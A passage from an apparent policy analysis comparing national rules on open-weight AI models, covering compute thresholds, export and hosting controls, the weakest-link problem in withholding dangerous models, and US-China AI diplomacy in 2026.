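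Trade bargaining is another possible motive. According to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), after Xi's recent visit to the United States, Washington and Beijing agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that the US might respond to the draft with restrictions of its own. Announcing controls before the talks would give Beijing something to offer, because it could later relax them. Beijing had already used the same catalogue to bargain over TikTok.

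France and Germany are the hardest cases to explain by regulatory culture. France wrote the precautionary principle into its constitution in 2005, although only for environmental harm. Germany has usually responded to disputed technologies with detailed statutes. Yet in 2023 both governments opposed binding rules for foundation model developers, when France had Mistral to protect and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Regulatory culture does not explain much if it gives way as soon as a national company stands to lose.

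Regulatory culture also does a poor job of explaining similarities between countries. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* discusses research finding that American and Chinese cities and regions face similar AI policy problems and often reach similar answers despite different national traditions. Few local governments make decisions about open weights, but the finding suggests that practical problems can matter more than national style.

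### Studies of how governments and experts talk about AI

Defenders of the cultural explanation can concede most of this and still reasonably argue that interests may decide whether a government tightens or loosens its rules, while culture influences which legal instrument it picks and how it justifies the choice. Claire Boine makes the related argument, in an essay on AI law, that the stories policymakers believe determine what the rules cover. Several recent studies have compared such stories across countries.

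In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analysed official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China published between 2023 and 2025. They used software to find pairs of policy terms that appeared within fifteen words of each other more often than chance would predict, then measured which terms connected most of the others.

In the European texts, the best-connected terms, such as "conformity assessment" (the check that some products must pass before sale), described certification. "Safety" appeared most distinctively with "health". The American texts centred on "risk" and on sectors such as education, employment and finance, and they linked safety with "robustness". The Chinese texts centred on generated content and its labelling, and *anquan* (safety or security) was closest to "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments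 use the same vocabulary for different things.

This supports the idea that regulatory culture shapes policy instruments, but the study has limits. The American texts include Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked, so part of the "American" pattern may reflect one administration. The researchers also built their own dictionary of more than 200 Chinese policy terms and kept words such as "safety" in the network even where the statistical filter would have removed them. The certification terms come mostly from the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, and its rules for developers of open models do not require certification.

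In *How national narratives drive AI policy* (MIT Science Policy Review, 2026), Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues argue that competing economic interests and technical disagreements do not fully explain why American, Chinese and European rules diverge. They attribute much of the divergence to national narratives, which they define as collective stories, rooted in history, about a people's identity and the government's role in technology. Their evidence is a set of case studies of pairs of powers, in which clashing narratives cause tension between the two and make wider agreements harder. They would like policymakers to understand each other's narratives, but think it more practical to cooperate in narrow technical areas where every side needs the same thing.

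The United States, China and the EU differ in both regulatory culture and interests, so a dispute between any two of them cannot show whether culture or interests caused it. South Korea and Japan would make a better pair because their market positions are similar.

Interviews can reveal disagreements that don't appear in official texts. For *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng (2025) interviewed 40 experts (18 in the United States, 12 in Germany and 10 in China) for 30 to 60 minutes each. They looked for "imaginaries", a term from Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim for shared visions of the future that institutions support. For each interview they recorded who promoted a vision, what kind of AI it concerned and how desirable it seemed, then compared the results across professions and countries.

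The interviews showed some national differences. Many Germans hoped that well-regulated innovation would give Europe more independence. American industry imagined Silicon Valley companies at the centre of regulation, while Chinese interviewees described AI as a trustworthy solution to social problems and expected the central government to keep it safe. But people within each country also disagreed. German companies criticised European rules as too general, and American academics and campaigners rejected the industry's view. Some views also crossed borders. Some Chinese interviewees called Europe's data protection law a "perfect protocol", and people in all three countries described a race in which their own side might fall behind.

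Richter and colleagues conclude that national views of AI are not uniform, which counts against the simplest version of the cultural theory. But their sample is small, and the Chinese part is lopsided, with seven academics, three people from industry, no campaigners and no journalists, since those they approached declined. They list government among the groups they studied, but their breakdown of interviews has no category for officials. They also recruited partly through their interviewees' contacts, which tends to produce a sample of people who know and agree with each other. The journal received the article in November 2024, before DeepSeek's success in 2025, and the Chinese interviewees regretted that their country had no counterpart to ChatGPT. The questions concerned AI in general, so the study provides little evidence about open weights.

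Larger collections of documents have similar gaps. An article summarised by BISA, the British International Studies Association, draws on 81 American, Chinese and European documents but stops in mid-2023, before most of the decisions about open models. *Taming the Artificial, Ordering the Social*, a Max Planck Institute for the History of Science project that has run since 2020, compares the same three powers. LSE Business Review's *How countries write their AI futures* looks at more national strategies and finds that governments combine their priorities in more ways than the American, European and Chinese models suggest. This research is better evidence of how people justify AI policy than of what governments then do.

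### Thresholds, exemptions, tests and courts

The thresholds in rules for open models do not vary between countries in the way we would expect if regulatory culture shaped them. California, New York, Illinois, South Korea and the Chinese draft all use 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Biden's 2023 order. California's legislators and Beijing's ministries have very different traditions, so copying is a likelier explanation than culture. The reasons for the thresholds are similar too. Yuyuan Tantian says that clear numbers spare companies from guessing what officials want, an argument that American companies would recognise. The lower European threshold looks precautionary, but it also suited Mistral at the time. The most distinctive Chinese test covers models that rank among the world's ten best, and it reflects competition between countries more than any habit of regulating risk.

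The cultural explanation fits exemptions better. The United States, the EU and China all treat published weights favourably, perhaps because older export rules already exempted information in the public domain, but their conditions and justifications differ. The Commission requires a suitable licence and emphasises research and transparency. The Chinese ministry would require a filing and emphasises international exchange. The White House set no such conditions, and the American AI Action Plan emphasises startups and global competition.

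Government testing does not fit Jasanoff's expectation that American expert bodies work in public. The NSA's hacking test and the White House framework are secret, but CAISI published its results on Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AISI. The type of agency explains this difference better than nationality, because intelligence agencies usually keep their methods secret and standards bodies usually publish theirs.

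The differing role of courts is the best evidence that regulatory culture shapes these decisions. The United States is the only place where people who design licensing schemes for model weights spend much of their effort on making the schemes survive a constitutional challenge. China's highest court has instead issued general guidance to judges, which Yablonskaya summarises. The European Commission withdrew its liability proposal and kept the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on models. British ministers left liability to a slow review by the Law Commission.

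The cultural explanation therefore works for courts and, in part, for exemptions, but not for thresholds or tests. Countries seem to adopt each other's technical tools more easily than each other's ideas about who may challenge an official and what reasons the official must give.

### Why the scores are uncertain

With only seven cases, a theory could fit most of them by chance. A worthless theory with an even chance of fitting each case would fit at least five of the seven about 23% of the time. Among five such theories, there would be a 72% chance that at least one did so well. The cases are also not independent, since South Korea probably borrowed its threshold and Britain wrote many of its older rules as a member of the EU.

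Anyone who judges the theories now already knows what the governments did, so a vague theory is easy to stretch to fit. For example, the South Korean ministry's broad law and flexible enforcement match the country's tradition, but they could also be a way of hedging. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes South Korea, Singapore and India as swing states that delay and hedge, align selectively with larger powers and mediate between their rules. A law that looks strict to the EU but restricts almost nobody at home would suit that strategy. The Stanford memo supports this reading, since it found that governments pursue AI sovereignty mainly to manage their dependence on others. If hedging explains the law, regulatory culture explains less of it.

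Two of the cultural theories rest on Western cases and make no prediction for the four Asian countries. Jasanoff and Kim did compare nuclear power in the United States and South Korea in 2009, and found that Korean leaders presented it chiefly as a way to develop the nation. South Korea's science ministry now talks about AI in a similar way. Kagan's theory covers more countries, but it may be right about China for the wrong reason. One reason Chinese companies do not fight the ministries in court is that the Communist Party controls the courts, a feature of the political system that would remain however people argued about risk.

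### Predictions for 2027 and 2028

Events that have not happened yet make a fairer test. The theories disagree about four of them. The percentages are rough judgements.

| Event | Check on | Regulatory culture | Market position | Security competition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China issues its final catalogue and keeps automatic licences for open releases | 31 October 2027 | Yes, with room for officials to refuse | Yes, while Chinese models trail the best closed ones | No, the strongest models need ordinary licences | 65% |
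| The European Commission formally asks a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall an open model | 31 December 2027 | Yes, before anyone has proved harm | No, or only for a foreign developer | Yes, for a Chinese model first | 5% |
| An American model becomes the best open model, and federal officials delay its successor's release | Six months after it takes the lead | No, since officials and companies distrust prior approval | Yes, since the leader no longer needs openness to catch up | Yes, if it is very good at hacking | 35%, if an American model takes the lead |
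| South Korea publishes the weights of its planned frontier model | 31 December 2028 | No clear prediction | Yes, to win users from Chinese models | No, if it is very good at hacking | 50% |

China's ministries took about a year to finish the catalogue revision they published in draft in December 2022, and about six months to finish the one from January 2025. A similar delay would put the final AI list between May and October 2027. The ministries may feel less urgency this time because companies already have to register their exports. The licence for open releases will matter to several companies, since Rong counts both Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 among the models above two trillion parameters. If the final text keeps the automatic licence after Chinese models have caught up with the best American ones, that will count against both rival theories.

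The European estimate is low for practical reasons. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The first case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, both closed developers, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A serious incident involving an open model could change the Commission's priorities quickly. If the Commission then acted against a Chinese model and ignored an equally dangerous one from Mistral, that would support the market explanation over the precautionary one.

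American policy is now to discourage Chinese open models without banning them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had not blacklisted their developers over distillation and was relying on procurement limits and support for American alternatives. A leading American open model would be a harder test, but one may not arrive for a while, since Amazon's Ergo is still about three months further behind the best closed models than K3.1 Pro is.

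Government intervention may also be hard to observe. Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 without issuing a formal order, and they could make the same request of a company about to publish its weights. A credible report of such a request should therefore count toward the prediction, as a public order would. A company that agreed to wait would have no order to challenge in court, so the lawsuit that Kagan's theory predicts would not occur.

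## What national differences mean for limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities

If an official persuades one company to keep its weights private, that protects other countries only until someone elsewhere publishes an equally capable model. The seven jurisdictions differ in which developers they can reach, what evidence they want and how much they gain from open models, so they are unlikely to reach the same decision about the same model at the same time. Everyone's protection then depends on the least restrictive country, which is called a weakest-link problem.

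### The weakest link in numbers

Suppose five countries each have a developer that could publish a model able to attack hospital networks, and each country independently has a 90% chance of withholding it. The chance that all five withhold is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes even though every government is strict. For a 90% chance that all five withhold, each country would need about a 98% chance of withholding. If each country's chance stayed at 90% and the same choice came up for four models in a row, the chance that nobody ever published would be 12%.

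Real governments watch each other. If they copied each other, so that all five withheld the model or none did, the chance of success would rise to 90%. If no two ever lapsed at the same time, it would fall to 50%. The second pattern is also plausible. The only company offering an open model of a certain strength will attract the most users, so each country that holds back makes publishing more attractive to the rest.

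Delays work in a similar way. If three countries would hold a model back for 6, 12 and 18 months, the worldwide delay is 6 months. Extending the shortest delay to 9 months would give everyone 3 more months, while extending the longest to 24 would change nothing. Negotiators should therefore spend most of their effort on the most permissive country, which usually has the least interest in agreeing.

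On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as available across borders, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. These releases are weaker evidence that foreign models can undercut a national restriction than their dates suggest. Z.ai can't have prepared its release overnight, and in AISI's hacking tests GLM-5.2 matched closed models several months older than Mythos 5. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, was a closer substitute. Even if the American order had stayed in force, it would have denied foreigners similar hacking ability for less than five months.

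### Why the problem is smaller than it looks

Few countries have a developer that can reach the frontier. The best open models are Chinese. AKE Group's *China* (2026), a risk consultancy's briefing, reports that independent evaluators ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third among all model families in July. Amazon and Mistral trail the best Chinese developers. If only the American and Chinese decisions matter, and each country independently has a 90% chance of withholding a model, there is an 81% chance that both withhold it. But that assumes each government decides for all its companies. If Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai each decided independently, with the same 90% chance of withholding, the chance that all four would withhold is only 66%.

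The earlier example also assumed that all three countries had the model on the same day. Suppose instead that the second country's developer gets there four months after the first, and the third country's developer eight months after the first. With delays of 18, 12 and 6 months, the weights would appear in months 18, 16 and 14, so the first open release would come in month 14. If other governments then slowed the third developer by three months, for example by denying it chips, its weights would appear in month 17. The second country's weights would come out first, in month 16, so the three-month slowdown would delay the first open release by two months.

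Hardware requirements slow the spread of capabilities after a model's release. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) notes that the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 would need at least 18 such chips just to hold its weights. For models of this size, Commey suggests counting access from the day a user has both the weights and the means to run them. A criminal can still rent the chips or pay a company that hosts the model, and a smaller model trained on K3's answers might keep much of K3's skill.

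A delay is also more valuable if people use it to fix their systems. Commey calculates the chance that defenders who receive a model early will finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the delay lasts τ years, the chance is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

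In Commey's baseline, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers almost thirteen (λ = 0.95). A 6-month delay then succeeds 60% of the time, a 12-month delay 70%, and an 18-month delay 72%. On these assumptions, if countries choose different delays and the shortest one decides the outcome for all of them, a 6-month delay in one country lowers the chance of success by about 12 percentage points compared with 18 months everywhere. The loss is no larger because most of the benefit comes in the first six months. The odds are much worse if defenders take two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year delay then succeeds about 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely help. Commey chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

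Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get one like it. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights or use a rival model, while a small hospital can do neither, so restriction can leave defenders further behind the most dangerous attackers. But ordinary criminals also lack alternatives, and a public release gives them almost the full benefit. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%. When Commey narrowed or widened the range of assumptions, permanent control's share ranged from 8% to 32%, so two governments could run the same calculation in good faith and choose opposite policies.

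### Similar thresholds with different purposes

Compute thresholds look like the beginning of a common rule, since several governments use the same one, though the EU's is a tenth as large.

| Rule | Training operations | Other conditions | What crossing the threshold leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None, but the developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk | Notice to the Commission, testing and risk reduction |
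| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties | A published safety plan and incident reports |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ | State-of-the-art technology and a wide, serious effect on lives, safety or rights | Risk assessments and incident reports |
| China's draft | 10²⁶ | None; two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten also counts | An export licence, automatic for a first open release |
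| US rule of January 2025, since rescinded | 10²⁶ | Closed weights, and stronger than the best open model | A licence to export the weights |

Suppose a company that does business in the EU, California, South Korea and China trains an open model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the European threshold. In California it would publish a summary of its risk assessments when it uploaded the weights. In South Korea it might have to submit documents to the ministry three months after finding that the model qualified. If it were a Chinese company, it would also file in Beijing. None of these governments would require it to delay the upload until officials were satisfied that the model was safe.

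Governments probably copied their computation thresholds from one another, but they use them for different purposes. The European Commission treats heavy computation as a sign of danger. American states use it, together with revenue, to identify companies large enough to handle the paperwork. South Korea uses it as the first of three filters, and China uses it to identify technology it does not want to lose to foreign buyers. Under the rescinded American rule, officials wanted to keep closed weights away from rivals. Negotiators could therefore agree on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and still disagree about how to use it.

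Governments also disagree about when a modified model counts as a new one, as the European and South Korean rules on fine-tuning showed. The rescinded American rule used a different test. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it controlled a closed model built on an open one only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher.

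A common computation threshold would still be useful for deciding which developers to question. Companies know in advance roughly how much computation a training run will take, so officials could act before the model exists. But the threshold is a poor basis for deciding what to stop, because a small model that had learned hacking from a larger one could fall far below every threshold in the table.

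### Shared tests and notice before release

A more direct approach would be for countries to agree on tests for dangerous capabilities and impose stricter conditions on any model found to have them. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, favours basing rules on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone. An earlier article in Just Security similarly recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks. Britain and the United States have already tested K3 together and published the results.

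Agreeing on a test would not settle how regulators should respond to the scores. The two regulators who disagreed about K3.1 Pro had the same scores. Commey points out that two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if attackers can easily find a substitute for only one of them, or if defenders can put one to use sooner.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The American test of hacking ability is classified, and Conner says it is unclear whether the White House framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to the American models it is supposed to compare with open ones. Washington and Beijing are even less likely to exchange hacking tests, since each would learn which attacks the other fears. They could exchange results instead, but each would have to trust that the other had tested properly. Companies don't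 share a standard either. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Advance notice would require less trust. A government that learned of a planned open release would tell others the date and the test results, without asking for their approval. Much of the information already exists, because developers must notify the Commission and Chinese companies must register certain exports. Giving notice would also reveal little that matters, since foreign intelligence services will be able to download the model a few weeks later.

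A longer notice period would give defenders a much better chance of finishing in time. With Commey's baseline rates, that chance would be about 8% with 12 days, the gap before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, and 31% with 60 days. Both figures assume that defenders get the model on the first day, which is harder to arrange than a letter between ministries.

The American exemption for open models is an obstacle to a shared duty to give notice, because China would have little reason to accept one if American companies were exempt. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers of open models should not be excused from reducing foreseeable risks, though it agrees with the industry that banning the models would be a terrible idea. A duty to give notice is compatible with American distrust of licences, because nobody would need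 permission.

### Where export controls still work

Export controls can still work after publication, as Khawam argues, but only at chokepoints, which are things users cannot easily do without and only a few suppliers control. The weights are a chokepoint until the developer uploads them. After that, officials have to focus on what people need to run the model, mainly chips, hosting companies and related commercial services.

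The June order against Anthropic shows how powerful and blunt a control on a hosted model can be. According to Khawam, the order covered even foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had consistently held that using cloud software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export. The legal basis for controlling the weights themselves is stronger. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that when the administration rescinded the January 2025 rule, it left the underlying statute and regulations in place, so it could write another control on weights without asking Congress. China's draft does not control remote access, so the two governments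 would have to agree on what counts as an export before they could coordinate their controls.

Regulating hosting companies is a promising way to limit misuse of the largest open models, because few customers can run such models themselves. A government could require hosts on its territory to identify their customers, filter requests for help with attacks and report suspicious use. These rules would restore some of the monitoring that is lost when a developer publishes the weights, and they would affect honest users much less than a ban. Criminals could move to a host in a more lenient country, but this is a smaller problem than a lenient country allowing the release of weights, because a host needs expensive chips and police can put pressure on a company they can locate. Hosting rules would not affect smaller models that run on a laptop.

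Governments can also control chips, which customs officers can physically find. *The Open-Weight Paradox* likens open weights to encryption software, which people can copy, rather than to uranium centrifuges, which inspectors can count. It concludes that governments should regulate hardware and fund trials of chips that let others verify how they are being used. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, modelled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which national agencies would apply common control lists. China, which publishes the best open models, is not a member of Wassenaar, so the new system would need a different membership to include it.

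Existing chip controls are hard to enforce. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect resale through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls don't provide any of these abilities. They may also delay the next dangerous model but make its developer more likely to publish the weights, since a shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies publish theirs.

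Restricting only American open models would achieve less than restricting Chinese ones too. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that developers have built more than 200,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. It argues that stopping American open releases would probably send the rest of the world to Chinese models without slowing China. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the Chinese strategy with that of the telecoms company Huawei: give the model away, sell everything around it and profit from the dependency. If she is right, China has a commercial reason to keep releasing its models after other countries stop, but its companies could lose business if other governments restricted the cloud services they sell.

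### Agreements among developers, or better defences

A few companies release the most capable open models, so an agreement among them might be quicker than a treaty. Moonshot already compares its models with closed ones that have been public for at least three months, and other developers could adopt the same rule. If every open developer promised not to exceed that baseline, open models would stay at least three months behind the best closed ones. The limit would then rise as quickly as the fastest closed company released better models.

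Voluntary promises also have a poor record so far. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had published its most advanced open models without any public assessment against its own safety framework, which did not require one. They saw no way for outsiders to check whether companies followed their own frameworks. If companies agreed to withhold products, one that left the agreement would gain the users whom the others had turned away. Such an agreement might also break American competition law, which is why the Manhattan Institute proposed an exemption for cooperation on safety.

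Countries can prepare defences without any AI developer's consent. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a discussion among China specialists from June 2026, one contributor suggests that the United States and China could begin by agreeing to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A company that sells DNA can refuse to supply a dangerous sequence whichever model the customer used to design it. Sellers that do not screen would leave a gap, but they have to ship a physical product, which is easier to intercept than a file.

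Computer systems are harder to protect. Another contributor reports that Chinese security companies admit that nobody can fix every flaw and that they lack tools comparable to Mythos. Anthropic gave Mythos first to a small group of organisations and later to about 150 more. The EU's cybersecurity agency was not invited until around June, and Chinese officials asked for access but did not get it. This gave some defenders the kind of head start Commey describes, but left out most of the world's defenders. Governments without access have good reason to want an equally capable open model, even a dangerous one.

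### Cooperation without a single standard of proof

All these options require governments that trust different kinds of evidence to accept each other's judgements to some extent. Jasanoff (2013) proposes a principle for this situation in *Epistemic Subsidiarity*. Subsidiarity means taking decisions at the lowest level of government that can handle them, so that a distant authority doesn't override local values. Her version also protects each country's way of deciding what counts as proof. She thinks a people's preferred style of reasoning deserves the same respect as its choice of voting system. She distinguishes three ways for countries to live with such differences.

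Under coexistence, each country does as it likes, provided that its choices don't undermine anyone else's. The EU applies this idea to farming, so that people can grow and buy crops with or without genetic modification. This works only if the two kinds stay apart, but honey bees crossed the barriers between them, and beekeepers could no longer guarantee that their honey was free of pollen from modified crops. Separation would be harder to maintain with model weights, which cross borders much more easily than bees do.

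Under cosmopolitanism, countries try to understand the reasons for each other's rules and accept the rules that don't threaten their own aims. Jasanoff thinks this tends to fail because countries have unequal power. After a gas leak at an American company's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, Indian lawyers developed new theories about a parent company's liability. An American judge sent the case back to India, and their theories had no influence on American law. A country that imports all its AI models similarly has little influence when Washington or Beijing decides which ones it may have.

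The third way, constitutionalism, would govern national differences through shared principles about what countries owe each other. She considers it the most demanding, because governments would first have to spell out how they use experts, and few have done so.

Supporters of harmonised rules can reply that common standards prevent the failures in the earlier calculations, let companies comply only once, and make one country's test results useful in another. Jasanoff objects that harmonisation often presents one country's way of reasoning as science. When the United States went to the World Trade Organization to challenge Europe's delays over genetically modified crops, she and several colleagues submitted a brief arguing that what counts as an adequate risk assessment depends on how much people know about a product and how far they agree on regulating it. Knowledge and agreement were both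 low for modified crops. Jasanoff and her colleagues urged the WTO to check only whether a country had deliberated properly, but the panel did not follow their advice.

There is also little knowledge or agreement about open-weight models, so her objection to a single method of assessment is reasonable. But while Europe could refuse American modified maize, no country can refuse weights that another has allowed a company to publish. Even coexistence, the least demanding of her three models, requires a country not to undermine others' choices, and a country does undermine them when it allows the release of an AI model its neighbours consider dangerous. Her principle therefore supports some common obligations, though it doesn't settle which country's judgement of danger should prevail.

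One compromise would be for governments to agree on a common obligation but let each choose how to assess models. For example, they might agree to wait at least six months before allowing anyone to publish a model that they had found able to take over a well-defended company network. Britain could rely on AISI's experiments, the Commission on developers' documents and its scientific panel, China on its ministries' experts and the United States on its classified test. They would all impose the same minimum delay, and only the delay matters in the example of 6, 12 and 18 months. A government that wanted to cheat could choose a method that would never detect the capability, so the others would need at least the right to ask for its reasons, and preferably the right to run their own tests.

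### Diplomacy in 2026

Nothing the United States and China agreed in 2026 went that far. Their only previous AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, had made little progress, and according to ChinaFile, China sent foreign ministry officials instead of technical experts. American interest in talks revived after Mythos was announced in April 2026. In May, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out best practices to keep such models away from non-state actors. Taken literally, that aim rules out publishing the models' weights, since publication makes them available to everyone. Neither government drew this conclusion. Washington exempted open models from its testing framework in August, and Chinese officials celebrated Kimi K3.

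At their summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' statements, printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and the Chinese call it AI. Neither passage mentions open weights. According to China's account of the talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts welcomed the new working groups.

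Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. The channel suits closed models better than open ones, because Moonshot would know nothing about an attack that used a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro, and Beijing could truthfully say so. It would be more useful for open models if the two governments also used it to announce planned releases.

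American officials have set a limit on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to regulate AI. A common licensing authority therefore looks impossible for now, though exchanging notices might stay within that limit. On 11 November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Neither side had announced an agreement on open models by early December.

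Other governments have said even less about open weights. Özcan and colleagues describe a declaration from a Paris summit in February 2025, which had 64 signatories but was not signed by the United States or Britain. It endorsed open-source AI for the public without distinguishing the most advanced models from the rest. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Outside testing before release would help with open models, but without China the promise does not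 cover the companies that publish the strongest ones.

On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His appeal, as reported, covers AI in general and includes no separate proposal for open models. If open models keep trailing closed ones by only two to six months, they will probably match every closed model now on sale before his deadline.
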